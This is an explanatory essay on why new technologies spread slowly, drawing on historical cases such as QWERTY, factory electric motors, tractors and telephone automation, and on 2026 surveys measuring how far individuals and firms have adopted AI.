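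Suppose everyone in a town uses one messaging app and a better one appears. Let q be the advantage of the new app when each has the same number of users, and k the value of being able to reach everybody in town. If a person expects a share s of the others to be on the new app, she should move when

q + k·s > k·(1 − s), or s > 1/2 − q/(2k)

If the new app's advantage (q) is 4 and the full value of the network (k) is 10, a user should move only if she expects at least 30% of the town to be on the new app. If everyone moved together, each person would be better off by 4. But if everyone expects the others to stay, they all stay, and each is behaving sensibly. A price cut worth 2 lowers the threshold to 20%. Moving alone would be worthwhile only if the new app's advantage exceeded 10.

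Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner called this failure to move "excess inertia" in their 1985 article *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*. They considered firms deciding whether to leave an old technical standard. If every firm knows that all the others want to move, they all move, since the first can count on the rest to follow. But if firms are unsure what the others want, two that both mildly favour the new standard may each be willing to follow but not to lead, so neither moves. Talking beforehand solves that problem, but it can make inertia worse when only one firm wants to change, even if that firm would gain more than the other would lose.

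### The disputed case of the keyboard

The QWERTY keyboard is the best-known example of a population stuck with an inferior standard, though it may not be a true one. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), the economic historian Paul David argued that the layout won through early accidents. Its designers in the 1870s were trying to stop type bars from jamming. Typists then learned QWERTY because most offices had it, and offices bought QWERTY machines because most typists knew it. August Dvorak patented a rival layout in 1936. David cites US Navy experiments in which the extra speed of retrained typists paid for their retraining within ten days of full-time work. If that is right, employers passed up a very large gain for decades.

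In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis re-examined the experiments. The Navy had not compared similar groups of typists, and Dvorak was probably involved in the tests. A better-controlled study for the US government in 1956 retrained ten QWERTY typists on Dvorak's layout. They needed more than 25 days, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed. The researcher then gave them further training alongside ten typists who had stayed with QWERTY, and the QWERTY group improved more.

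These findings affect how long it takes to recover the time spent relearning. If relearning takes 100 hours and the new layout is 5% faster, someone who types four hours every working day saves about 48 hours a year and recovers the time in about two years. Someone who types for an hour a day needs about eight. For most people, switching isn't worth the time, so a coordination problem isn't needed to explain why they don't switch.

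Liebowitz and Margolis have the stronger argument about this keyboard. The coordination problem has nearly disappeared, because any typist can now switch her own computer to Dvorak's layout in the settings without buying anything or persuading her employer. Very few do, which further supports their view. David's general mechanism could still be right, since a bad example doesn't refute it, but it needs other evidence.

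### India's cash shortage

On 8 November 2016 the Indian government announced that the two highest-value banknotes in common use would stop being legal tender at midnight. They made up 86% of the value of cash in circulation, and printing replacements took months. *Shocks and Technology Adoption* (2023), by Nicolas Crouzet, Apoorv Gupta and Filippo Mezzanotti, uses the resulting cash shortage to study electronic wallets, which let customers pay shops by phone. A wallet is of little use to customers or shops if few of the other group use it.

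New notes reached the public through bank branches with a currency chest, which holds cash for the central bank. The notes took longer to reach districts where fewer banks had a chest, so the shortage was worse there. Crouzet and colleagues compared shops' use of a leading digital wallet before and after the announcement, in districts more and less exposed to the shortage. Use rose more where cash was scarcer, and it stayed higher after the notes had come back.

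Learning could produce the same pattern, since a shopkeeper who is forced to try the wallet may find that he likes it. Learning seems to have had this effect when the London Underground strike pushed commuters onto new routes. But the response was also stronger near places where many shops already took the wallet, which fits a network effect better than learning. In the researchers' model, adoption would have been about 45% lower without the benefit that each user brings to others. That figure depends on the model, but the lasting difference between districts comes directly from comparing them.

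If network effects keep people from adopting a technology, a push that lasts a few months can lead to permanent adoption, because by the end enough people use the technology to make it worth keeping. Digital wallets did not displace cash in India, though. By the spring of 2018, the value of notes in circulation was back above its level before the 2016 demonetisation announcement.

### Which uses of AI depend on other people

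Most personal uses of AI involve no network effect. The property manager can have a model summarise a lease without asking the tenant, and a landlord can read a complaint without knowing that a chatbot drafted it. Excess inertia is therefore no reason to expect slow adoption for tasks like these.

For other tasks, someone besides the user has to change too. An AI assistant can return a parcel or book a dentist only if the shop or the surgery lets software into its system. A pupil may learn more from an AI tutor than from homework, but still has to do the homework until the school stops setting it. A patient can ask a model about a rash, but her employer will probably still want a doctor's note. In these cases the old practice can continue even when the tool is free and very good, because the person using the tool doesn't control the practice.

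AI has an advantage over the electronic wallet because it can often work with the older methods other people still use. If a dentist takes bookings only by telephone, conversational software can make the call. If a bookkeeper's clients bring paper receipts, a model can read photographs of them. Mobile phones spread in a similar way, since their owners could call people who had only landlines. The number of tasks AI can handle this way depends partly on whether the people on the other side accept it, and a busy receptionist may hang up on an automated caller.

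### The products that left no curve

Charts of how fast households took up new technologies usually show the refrigerator, the television, the mobile phone and the internet, but rarely include products that never reached a tenth of homes, such as home 3D television and Google's camera glasses of 2013. Suppose twenty products come out, and five spread quickly, five spread slowly and ten disappear. If the chart leaves out the ten that disappeared, half of the products on it will have spread quickly, compared with a quarter of all twenty.

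The cross-country studies have the same problem. Comin and Mestieri drew on a collection of 104 technologies and kept the 25 major ones with good coverage of rich and poor countries. They then used only the 65% of their estimates that were plausible and precise. These choices make sense for studying economic growth, but they mean that the average lag describes technologies important enough for statisticians in many countries to count.

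AI as a whole has clearly not faded as 3D television did, but the popularity of chatbots doesn't show that a particular use of AI will last. Each use needs its own evidence that people keep using AI that way.

A technology that reaches a large share of homes may not keep it. According to EIA, 32% of American homes used mostly compact fluorescent bulbs in 2015, slightly more than used mostly incandescent or halogen ones. By 2024 the share had fallen to 7%. A forecaster in 2015 might well have expected fluorescent bulbs to replace the rest, since they cost less to run, lasted longer and had been officially encouraged for years.

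## Why organisations change more slowly than individuals

The property manager who summarises leases with an AI model can start without asking anyone, as long as nobody forbids it. If her firm has twelve managers and wants to handle all its leases this way, someone has to decide whether tenants' details may go to an outside company, who is responsible for mistakes in the summaries, and where to file them. The managers also need training, and the firm's records software has to accept the new documents.

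A firm that bought 12 AI subscriptions at $240 each a year would spend $2,880 on them. Training each person for 15 hours at $40 an hour would add $7,200. A senior employee would need 200 hours at $60 an hour to work out the new procedure, which adds $12,000, and connecting the software would cost another $10,000. The first-year total would be $32,080, so a free tool would save the firm only 9%.

Most of what an organisation spends on adopting a new technology goes on complementary changes to workflow, skills, software or buildings. Without these changes the technology yields little, which also makes it hard to judge beforehand. If a firm's managers use an AI tool to read leases but a partner still rereads every lease on Friday, the firm might gain $2,000 a year. If it also reorganised the Friday review, it might gain $30,000. Reorganising the review without the tool could lose it money. A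 firm that tries the tool for a month and changes nothing else will see only the smaller gain, and may reasonably conclude that the tool isn't worth the trouble.

### From mainframes to client/server

In the late 1980s, large American organisations ran their payrolls, accounts and reservations on mainframes, big central computers that did nearly all the processing while staff typed at simple terminals. The alternative was client/server computing, in which a personal computer on the clerk's desk (the client) handles the typing and display, and a shared machine (the server) looks up or changes the records on request. It was meant to offer the power of a mainframe and the convenience of a PC on cheaper hardware.

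Bresnahan and Greenstein (1996), in *Technical Progress and Co-invention in Computing and in the Uses of Computers*, studied the switch from mainframes to client/server computing using a series of surveys that covered more than half of the country's large-scale computing users. They looked at when each establishment began using client/server, moved its main work across and removed its last mainframe, and found a large gap between these events. Mainframe makers' sales and profits fell dramatically as buyers put their new money elsewhere, but buyers kept their old machines running, and the mainframe capacity installed in corporate data centres continued to grow, though more slowly, through the early part of the switch.

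Bresnahan and Greenstein tested proxies for two popular explanations of the delay against what the establishments did, and rejected both. One was that customers were locked in to a supplier such as IBM, in which case those most dependent on one maker's equipment should have moved last. The other was that computing departments obstructed a change that threatened their jobs.

Establishments tended to move late if their applications were complex or unique to them, because these had the highest switching costs. A standard accounting package has many buyers, so a software company can rewrite it once for all of them. A reservation system that one firm has adjusted for twenty years contains rules that nobody else uses and that some of the firm's own staff no longer know about. To move the system, the firm has to find those rules, decide which it still needs and build them again. Bresnahan and Greenstein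 call this work "co-invention" because users have to invent part of the technology themselves. Software tools on the market could do little to make it cheaper.

Hardware historically took between a fifth and a quarter of a typical central computing facility's budget. Even if new machines had been free, the facility would still have had at least three-quarters of its usual spending, plus the cost of moving to them.

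Part of the delay was deliberate. Users told the researchers in interviews that they were waiting for client/server to mature, and some may have decided to wait after trying it. In earlier work on the same market, Bresnahan and Greenstein also found that many buyers chose to wait, and gave organisations' internal costs of adjustment as the main explanation. The two explanations are hard to separate because a technology matures partly through early users' co-invention, some of which a firm that waits can copy.

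Language models might weaken this obstacle, since they can write software for one firm's unusual rules more cheaply than any software company could in 1990. Someone still has to find out what the rules are, and choose between those in the manual and those the payroll clerks follow.

### Electric motors in factories

*The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), by the economic historian Paul David, is the best-known history of complementary change. Economists were then puzzled that productivity growth was still poor even though computers were widespread. David pointed out that electricity had produced a similar lag. Edison opened central generating stations in London and New York in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share passed half only around 1920 and, according to Warren Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983), reached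 about 78% by 1929.

A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned a long shaft under the ceiling, and belts ran from the shaft to each machine. The whole system had to turn whenever any machine was in use. Machines that needed the most power had to stand near the engine, and mills had several storeys partly to keep the shafts short.

Many of the first factories to electrify replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and left the shafts and belts where they were. This saved some fuel. The larger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor, an arrangement called unit drive. Factories could then arrange machines in the order of the work, and run or shut down a single department without the others. With no heavy shafts to hold up, a factory could be a light, one-storey building with room for overhead cranes. But a manufacturer who owned a sound four-storey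 mill couldn't get most of these gains without a new building.

Suppose a new building costs $100,000 and would let a firm save $5,000 a year by using unit drive. A firm that has to borrow at 6% would pay $6,000 a year in interest, so it would lose money by replacing a mill that still works. A growing firm that needs another building anyway gets the $5,000 at little extra cost. David found that the early users of the new layouts were mostly in fast-growing industries, such as tobacco, metal products and electrical machinery. The price of power also mattered, and electricity became much cheaper for factories only in the 1910s, as large regional utilities replaced small stations.

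The eventual gains were large. Manufacturing productivity grew about five percentage points a year faster in the 1920s than in the decade before, and David attributed roughly half of the acceleration to the spread of motors on individual machines. His estimate rests on a correlation across industries, but industries that built new plants in the 1920s probably improved other things at the same time.

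Bresnahan expected computers to take even longer than motors, because office work varies more from place to place than factory work does. Stanford News quotes him as saying that making aeroplanes and making bicycles are more alike than "Wal-Mart and Stanford are alike". A factory engineer could copy a layout from a trade journal, but a lettings office may have no equivalent drawing to copy.

### Tractors and horses

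In 1920, American farms had about 25.7 million horses and mules and 246,000 tractors. The number of animals fell to 14.5 million by 1940, and by 1960 there were about 3 million animals and 4.7 million tractors. Tractors were already on sale in 1910, yet they took some forty years after 1920 to replace nearly nine-tenths of these animals.

Rodolfo Manuelli and Ananth Seshadri argued in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion* (2014) that farmers' slow switch from horses to tractors can be explained without the lack of credit, small farms and attachment to horses that historians have blamed. In their model, farmers know everything relevant, pay nothing to switch and always choose the most profitable mix of horses, tractors and labour. When they ran the model with actual prices and wages from 1910 to 1960, and allowed for improvements in tractor quality, its farmers adopted tractors about as slowly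 as real farmers had.

Tractors replaced horses slowly for two main reasons. Early tractors could pull a plough but were no good for weeding between rows of growing corn, so a farmer who bought one still had to feed horses. General-purpose models, which could do both jobs, arrived with International Harvester's Farmall in 1924, and rubber tyres followed in the 1930s. Because tractors save labour, farmers also had less reason to buy one during the Depression, when farm labour was very cheap, than in the 1940s, when it became expensive.

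A hypothetical farm has six horses that each cost $100 a year to keep. A tractor would cost $300 a year, including fuel, and save 300 hours of hired labour.

| Tractor and wage | Saved on horses | Saved on labour | Gain after the tractor's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ploughs only (replaces two horses), 20 cents an hour | $200 | $60 | −$40 |
| Ploughs only, 60 cents an hour | $200 | $180 | $80 |
| General-purpose (replaces five horses), 20 cents an hour | $500 | $60 | $260 |

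The farmer in the top row is right to keep his horses, but someone who counted tractors in 1925 would have wrongly thought him backward.

Still, a frictionless model that fits the national total doesn't prove that there was no friction. A model with frictions and slightly different estimates of tractor quality, which is the hardest part to measure, might fit as well. There is also evidence of friction. In *Regulation and the Revolution in United States Farm Productivity* (1994), the historian Sally Clarke estimated how large a farm had to be for a tractor to pay for itself, and found that many Midwestern farms above that size still had none at the end of the 1920s. She argued that farmers feared taking on debt when a fall in crop prices could cost them the farm, and that they invested more once the New Deal steadied prices and supplied credit. So wages and tractor quality may explain most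 of the national delay, as Manuelli and Seshadri say, but many individual farms may still have been late to adopt tractors.

### Telephone operators

AT&T, the largest company in the United States for most of the twentieth century, took even longer to stop connecting calls by hand. Almon Strowger patented an automatic switch in 1891, and some independent telephone companies soon installed his switches. AT&T began converting in earnest in 1919. It had automated more than half of the American network by 1940 and retired its last manual exchange in 1978.

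James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross, in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, trace AT&T's delay in replacing telephone operators with machines to everything the company had built around the operator. The obstacle can't have been ignorance or a shortage of money. Besides plugging in cords, operators found the number when a caller gave only a name, wrote the tickets used for billing, and passed calls to other exchanges. Before machines could take over, customers needed telephones with dials and had to learn to use them, every line needed a number that a machine could read, and the company had to reorganise its directories and billing. Automatic exchanges also had to pass calls to and from manual ones for many years, because AT&T could not convert a large city all at once.

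The order in which AT&T converted its exchanges suggests that cost mattered too. It started with the large cities, where manual switching was most awkward. A hundred subscribers can form 4,950 pairs and ten thousand can form about 50 million, so a city needed many exchanges, and a call across town occupied operators in at least two of them. A large exchange could also spread the fixed cost of the machinery over more customers. In a small town, a few operators were cheaper than the machinery, and Feigenbaum and Gross conclude that automation became profitable there only as equipment got cheaper and subscriber numbers grew.

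Automating the telephone operator's task took AT&T almost sixty years from its first serious effort, even though the task looks ideal for automation because it is narrow, repetitive and easy to describe.

### Inertia or good judgement

The histories fit three explanations for why a firm is slow to change. The new technology may not yet be better for the work the firm does, as with the early tractor on a corn farm. It may be better but not by enough to pay for the conversion, as with unit drive for the owner of a mill in good condition. Or the firm may stay put even though the technology is worth the full cost of changing, and only this case is inertia.

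As with individuals, the remedy for slow change depends on its cause. The corn farmer will switch when the machines are better and the mill owner will switch when conversion is cheaper, but a firm held back by inertia has to change how it makes decisions.

Historians can seldom tell from adoption records why a firm adopted a technology when it did, because they have to estimate what the firm would have gained. Manuelli and Seshadri infer the gain from wages and prices, while Clarke infers it from the size of the farm. Such disputes could continue indefinitely over the same data. A cleaner test needs a technology that costs almost nothing to install and whose benefit to each firm can be calculated in advance.

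### The footballs of Sialkot

David Atkin and colleagues set their study, *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption* (2017), in Sialkot, a Pakistani city whose workshops make a large share of the world's hand-stitched footballs. A standard ball has 20 hexagons and 12 pentagons, which a worker stamps out of sheets of artificial leather with a metal die. Hexagons fit together without gaps but pentagons don't, so cutting pentagons wastes material. The researchers designed a new die that packs the pentagons more tightly, so a sheet yields about 270 instead of about 250.

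The saving was roughly 1% of a firm's costs, which would raise profit by around an eighth in a trade where profits are about 8%. The die is cheap, and nothing else in the workshop has to change.

The researchers gave the die to 35 randomly chosen firms and demonstrated it. Another 18 firms got its value in cash, and 79 got nothing. Fifteen months later, only about half a dozen firms in the whole sample were using the die in regular production. When the researchers asked owners why they weren't using it, the most common answer was that the cutters did not want to.

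The cutters had good reason to resist the new die. Most earned a fixed sum per piece, so they gained nothing from saving leather, and the die slowed them down while they got used to it. An owner who wanted to know whether the die was any good would naturally ask his head cutter, and some cutters told their employers that it didn't work. One of the firms that did adopt it was large and paid its cutters a regular salary.

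To test this explanation, the researchers ran another experiment among the firms that had received the die. At a random half of these firms, they offered one cutter and one printer about a month's earnings for showing the owner that they could use the new design. Within months, adoption in that group rose by about 30 percentage points compared with firms that received only a reminder of the die's benefits.

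Suppose the die saves the firm $50 a month, and a cutter who earns $150 a month works 20% more slowly for his first two months with it, which costs him $60. If the firm paid him a $150 bonus, it would recover the money in three months and save $50 a month from then on. Any payment larger than the worker's loss and smaller than the firm's total gain would leave both better off. Owners didn't offer one because they weren't sure the die worked, and the cutters, who were best placed to tell them, stood to lose money if the firm adopted it.

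The samples are small, with about fifteen firms in each half of the second experiment. The payment also came with a demonstration, so it may have worked partly by letting the owner see for himself. Even so, this is the strongest evidence in this literature that firms can refuse a profitable change. It also shows that the obstacle can come from one or two people and cost very little to remove.

### What holds firms back from AI

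The same questions apply to AI, though the data are poorer. *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, 2026), a UK government survey published in October 2026, drew on telephone interviews with 3,503 firms between January and April. About a third of them used AI. *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (Ingham, 2026) reports that the most common barrier was limited skills, expertise or understanding of where to use AI, cited by 67% of firms already using AI and 78% of those planning to. Among firms not using it, 65% cited the lack of a clear business case or proven return.

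The answer "skills" covers at least two problems. If staff can't write a good prompt, the firm can send them on a course. But a course designed for every industry will help less if the firm doesn't know which of its tasks to hand over, which is a co-invention problem. Two-thirds of existing users still give "skills" as an answer, which suggests that much of the difficulty remains after a firm buys a tool.

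Firms that see no business case for AI may be right, like the farmer with the ploughing tractor. Adopters' results give them little reason to hurry. Ingham reports that half of adopters saw a rise in productivity, which they called modest, while 24% reported lower costs, 64% no immediate effect on costs and 9% an increase. But those figures come mostly from light use, such as generating text for administration, so the adopters may instead resemble the first electrified mills, which put a new motor on the old shaft. The survey can't show which comparison fits. Its interviews also ended in April, and a firm trying one of the models released since then might answer differently.

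The Next Web reports that 41% of businesses see no barriers to adopting AI, according to data from Britain's Office for National Statistics. This is less encouraging than it looks, because many of these businesses already use AI only in shallow ways. A firm that pays for a few chatbot subscriptions and plans nothing further hasn't come up against a barrier to report.

The results that managers report are ambiguous in the same way. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten said AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years, though they expected it to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three. The lack of effect so far fits David's account, in which years pass before a reorganisation pays off, but it is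 also what we would see if AI never paid off. The forecasts don't settle the question, because the executives are predicting results they have not yet seen.

### What employers do about it

People decide for themselves whether to try a chatbot at home, but at work much depends on their employer. In *Mind the Gap*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) compared surveys of workers and firms from 2025 and 2026 and found large differences in AI use between the United States and Europe, and among European countries. Differences in the workers and the kinds of firm that employ them account for an important part of the gap. AI use was also closely linked to how firms manage staff and whether they actively encourage its use.

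This fits the idea that firms hold back people who would otherwise switch. An employee who isn't sure she is allowed to paste a client's letter into a chatbot often won't, and a sentence from her manager could settle the matter. The causation could also run the other way, since a manager whose staff already use AI has more reason to endorse it. Or good management may lead to both the endorsement and the use. An experiment that assigned encouragement at random, as Atkin and colleagues assigned the bonus, would help distinguish these explanations.

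Encouraging staff to use AI doesn't remove every obstacle. In *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering*, Alami, Paja and Tiwari (2026) studied a large Danish software company a year after it had begun to promote AI. The company had appointed "AI ambassadors" and published a scale for staff to rate their own use. The researchers interviewed 21 people and found little opposition to AI itself. Where people used it less, the main reasons were compliance rules, a poor fit with some roles, and the difficulty of finding time to experiment alongside ordinary work.

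These engineers had a milder version of the Sialkot cutters' problem, though they weren't hiding a good tool from their employer, as some of the cutters did. They remained answerable for code they had not written, and checking it well enough to vouch for it took effort that the company had overlooked in its adoption plan. Alami and colleagues recommend that employers recognise this checking as legitimate work. If a firm counts only finished output, an engineer who checks carefully looks slower than a colleague who doesn't. The study is based on 21 interviews at one company, so it can show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

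### When AI speeds up one step

Software also offers the clearest measurement of what happens when AI speeds up one part of a longer process. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*. Downloads did not keep pace either.

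Before a release, someone has to decide what to build, review the code, test it and fix what the tests turn up. Let p be the share of the total work that goes into writing code, and k the factor by which AI speeds that part up. The work per release falls from 1 to

(1 − p) + p/k

If writing code is a third of the work on a release and becomes 2.8 times as fast, while the rest takes as long as before, each release takes about 79% of the time it used to, and the same team can produce about 27% more releases. Even if writing code took no time, the team could produce only 50% more.

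The match with the measured 30% is partly luck. The 180% figure is the top of a range, and more activity doesn't necessarily mean more useful code, since programmers with AI may submit work in smaller pieces or start more things that they later drop. But the calculation shows how a very large gain in one step can lead to only a small gain overall, even if nobody resists the change.

It also assumes that people can move to wherever the work piles up. If programmers write the code and a separate group of reviewers, already fully busy, has to approve it, faster programming lengthens the queue without increasing the number of releases. The firm gains only when it retrains programmers as reviewers, relaxes the rules on what needs a review, or speeds up reviewing too. Somebody has to notice the queue before the firm can make these complementary changes.

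At a lettings firm, leases may queue for a partner's approval. If managers summarise them in a third of the time it used to take, but the partner still signs everything off on Fridays, tenants get their keys no sooner.

### A clinic that gets stuck halfway

Even if everyone knows what to reorganise, nobody may want to go first, as with the town's messaging app. Ercole (2026) explores this in *The partial adoption trap* with a mathematical model of a clinic. The paper's running example is the AI scribe, software that listens to a consultation and writes the doctor's notes. Each doctor can ignore the scribe, use it to save time on her notes but otherwise work as before (partial adoption), or rebuild her working day around it, for instance by seeing more patients (which Ercole calls genuine adoption).

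The larger benefit, such as shorter waiting lists, appears only when enough doctors have rebuilt their day for the booking system and the support staff to change too. Let G be the share of genuine adopters and P the share of partial ones. Effective adoption is

e = G + γP

where γ, which is less than 1, reflects how little a partial adopter contributes. The collective benefit stays near zero until e approaches a threshold and then rises steeply. As in Lambiotte's model of fading skills, people copy those who are doing better, so whichever choice pays more will spread.

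Ercole leaves the quantities as symbols, so the numbers in this example are invented. Gains and losses are in hours a week. A partial adopter saves three hours on her notes and loses one correcting them, for a net gain of two. A genuine adopter saves two hours directly but loses six to the disruption of working differently from everyone around her. Once the clinic passes the threshold, she also gets ten hours' worth of the common benefit. If the threshold is 0.6, γ is 0.2 and the benefit arrives all at once, the clinic passes the threshold when half of its doctors are genuine adopters and the rest are partial adopters.

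Below that point, a doctor who fully adopts the scribe loses four hours a week compared with ignoring it, while colleagues who use it only for notes gain two. She goes back, or others decline to follow her. Above that point, she gains six hours and they still gain only two, so they follow her. The clinic can therefore settle into either full or partial adoption. If everyone starts by using the scribe only for notes, the clinic will stay there, although every doctor would gain four more hours a week if they all changed together.

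A survey of this clinic would record that 100% of its doctors had adopted AI.

Distrust can make matters worse. The doctors receive the ten hours only if the hospital shares the benefit, and once the gains exist it may be tempted to keep more of them, for example by filling the freed time with extra appointments. If doctors expect five hours instead of ten, a genuine adopter ends up only one hour ahead even when everybody has changed. Partial adoption is then better for each doctor than genuine adoption, however many others have changed, and coordination will not help. Like the cutters in Sialkot, the doctors would be refusing a change that benefits the organisation because they expect the burden to fall on them.

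Ercole uses the model to recommend that a hospital set by contract how gains will be shared before it asks anyone to change, convert whole teams at once so that no doctor has to go first, and pay early adopters for the disruption until the clinic passes the threshold. With the numbers above, that payment would have to be worth at least six hours a week, but only for as many doctors as are needed to reach that threshold.

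This theoretical model can show that such a trap is possible, but Ercole has not fitted it to data from any clinic, so it can't show that any hospital is in one. Some of its results follow almost directly from its assumptions. For example, Ercole concludes that the most valuable technologies are the hardest to adopt, but the model assumes that the most valuable ones need the most people to change together. It also assumes that a spell above the threshold makes changing permanently easier, even if the attempt fails, which people who have been through repeated reorganisations may doubt.

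The model's most important assumption for real organisations is that nobody is in charge. Its doctors gradually adopt whatever seems to be working for their colleagues. In many clinics, though, a manager can change the appointment template for everyone on the same day, which takes the group past the threshold at once. How far that works depends on how much control the manager has. A call-centre worker usually has to follow a new script, but a hospital consultant can often ignore a new template and keep to her own schedule.

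## What AI has displaced so far

A survey of Ercole's imaginary clinic would have found every doctor using AI, although their working day had hardly changed. Real figures on AI use can mislead in the same way, because most measure how many people or firms use AI at all, and only a few measure how much the older practice is still used.

Much of the newest American evidence comes from two sources. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* (2026) brings together several surveys. FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports a quarterly survey of working-age adults by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. The table shows their figures alongside a result from Epoch AI's July 2026 survey of workers.

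| Measure | Share | Who and when | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use generative AI | 62% | US adults, May 2026 | Stanford Digital Economy Lab |
| Use it every week | About 55% | US adults, 2026 | Stanford Digital Economy Lab |
| Use it every day | About 15% | US adults, 2026 | Stanford Digital Economy Lab |
| Used it for work in the past week | 39% | Employed adults, spring 2026 | FRED Blog |
| Working hours in which AI helped | 6.3% | Employed adults, spring 2026 | FRED Blog |
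| Working hours that AI saved | 2.2% | Employed adults, spring 2026 | FRED Blog |
| Say AI now does a task their team once gave to a colleague or contractor | 20% | Employed adults, July 2026 | Epoch AI |

About six adults in ten use generative AI, but it helps with only about one working hour in sixteen.

### How often people use it

Surveys disagree most about daily use. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a February Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults, about a quarter of whom said they used a chatbot daily. The survey found fewer users overall, 49%, perhaps because it asked only about chatbots. A March survey suggests much less daily use. Epoch AI's *AI is a common workplace tool* (2026) reports that half of adults had used AI in the past week. Of those, 34% had used it on one day and only 16% nearly every day, which is about 8% of all adults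 (Ipsos, 2026). Even on their heaviest day, 62% of past-week users had used it for just one or two quick tasks.

Differences in question wording probably explain part of the gap. Someone who opens a chatbot most days may call herself a daily user, but report only four days when a survey asks her to count the days in the past week. It is therefore risky to infer a trend from two surveys with different wording. Epoch AI and Ipsos began a monthly survey in October 2026, and Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) warns that the monthly survey's questions differ from those asked in March. For example, the scale for days of use now stops at "5 or more".

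Surveys with unchanged wording do show a rise in AI use. According to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), the share of adults who used AI daily for personal purposes rose from 15% to 21% between April and November 2025, while the share who never used it fell from about half to 38%.

Age divides users from non-users more than income, education or gender does. In the Pew survey, 66% of adults under 30 used chatbots, compared with 23% of those aged 65 and over. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, reports a gap of 53.6 percentage points between age groups in the use of generative AI. The gaps by income and education are about 21 points each, and the gap between men and women is 4.2 points.

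Gottfried and colleagues found that about seven in ten non-users thought it unlikely they would use a chatbot in the next year. If all of the 21% who thought it at least somewhat likely started, the share of adults using chatbots would rise by about 11 points, to 60%. Six in ten non-users said lack of interest was a major reason they didn't use chatbots, while fewer than a third said not knowing how was a major reason. Lack of interest is hard to interpret, because people who have never seen a chatbot do something they need have little reason to be interested.

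### How much work has moved

The figures for working hours allow a rough estimate of how much work people now do with AI. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026) ask people who used AI for their job in the previous week how many extra hours the same work would have taken without it. They count non-users as saving no time.

For every 100 hours that Americans worked in spring 2026, AI helped with about 6.3 and saved another 2.2. The assisted work would have taken 8.5 hours without AI, so AI cut the time by about a quarter and had some part in around 8% of what people got done. AI must have taken over less than that, because people still do much of the work in an assisted hour, and some of that work would never have been done without AI. These estimates rely on people's own guesses about time saved, which could be much too high or too low.

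Use also varies widely among people who do the same work. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) showed workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which they did, and which of those they did with generative AI. The share of workers using AI did not exceed 70% for any task. Equitable Growth's summary of the study, also titled *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), adds that the share was at least half for less than 3% of tasks, so for nearly every task, most workers still don't use AI.

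Such differences are hard to explain by the price or ability of AI, which are much the same for everyone. The researchers think part of the explanation is the time people spend learning to use AI, which they spend only once, like the bookkeeper's 15 hours. Workers who use AI for one task tend to use it for others, and experienced users use it for more tasks. Some people may simply like new tools, but when the researchers looked at influences on workplace use that have no obvious connection with personal taste, these also predicted use outside work. If they are right, people will keep moving tasks to AI for some time even if it gets no cheaper or better.

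### Why figures for firms run from under 20% to 78%

At the end of 2025, the share of firms using AI was 18% in the US Census Bureau's business survey and 78% in a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey of executives. The first figure counts every firm equally, while the second weights each firm by its number of employees (Allen 2026, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note).

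Suppose a town has nine firms with 5 staff each and one with 455, and only the large firm uses AI. Then 10% of firms use AI, but 91% of workers have an employer that uses it, even if most of the 455 have never opened it. US employment is also concentrated in large firms, though less so. Allen reports that firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of all firms but provide only 27% of jobs, while the 0.9% with at least 250 provide 56%. Large firms are also more likely to use AI. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) reports that in the Census survey, an average of 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees had used it by early October 2026, compared with 23.3% of those with one to four.

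Allen thought that such differences in what surveys count and which firms they sample were probably the main reason for the gap. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper by Bonney, Breaux and colleagues published a month later, suggests that weighting firms by employment explains less than a quarter of the gap on its own, because it raises the Census figure only from 18% to 32%.

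Estimates of AI use also depend on how the survey question is worded. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a firm had used AI in "producing goods or services" in the past two weeks. A lettings firm that used a chatbot to write its advertisements could reasonably have said no. The Bureau then asked about "any of its business functions", and Allen found that the share of manufacturers reporting AI use more than doubled. The new question's examples, such as machine learning and voice recognition, may still lead some owners to leave out an ordinary chatbot.

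In October 2026 the Bureau changed the question again to comply with an executive order. It now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that people used to call it AI. The new name seems to have made little difference so far. The share of firms answering yes was 24.6% in the last survey with the old wording and 24.2% and 25.0% in the next two, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The share had been 17.3% in November 2025.

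The answer can also depend on who in the firm responds. Senior executives may know about projects that the person filling in a Census form doesn't, and about a tenth of Census respondents say they don't know whether their firm uses AI. But executives may feel pressure to say their firm uses it. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, 69% of firms used AI, but executives' own use averaged 1.5 hours a week. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* notes that staff may also use AI when their firm has not formally adopted it.

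Payment records don't depend on who answers a survey, but they have other problems. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) cites a finding by Ramp, a company that manages business spending, that 55.9% of its American customers paid for an AI product in September 2026. Those customers are not a random sample of firms. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) notes that the figure misses free tools and AI features inside other software. The figure also includes firms that pay for a subscription nobody uses.

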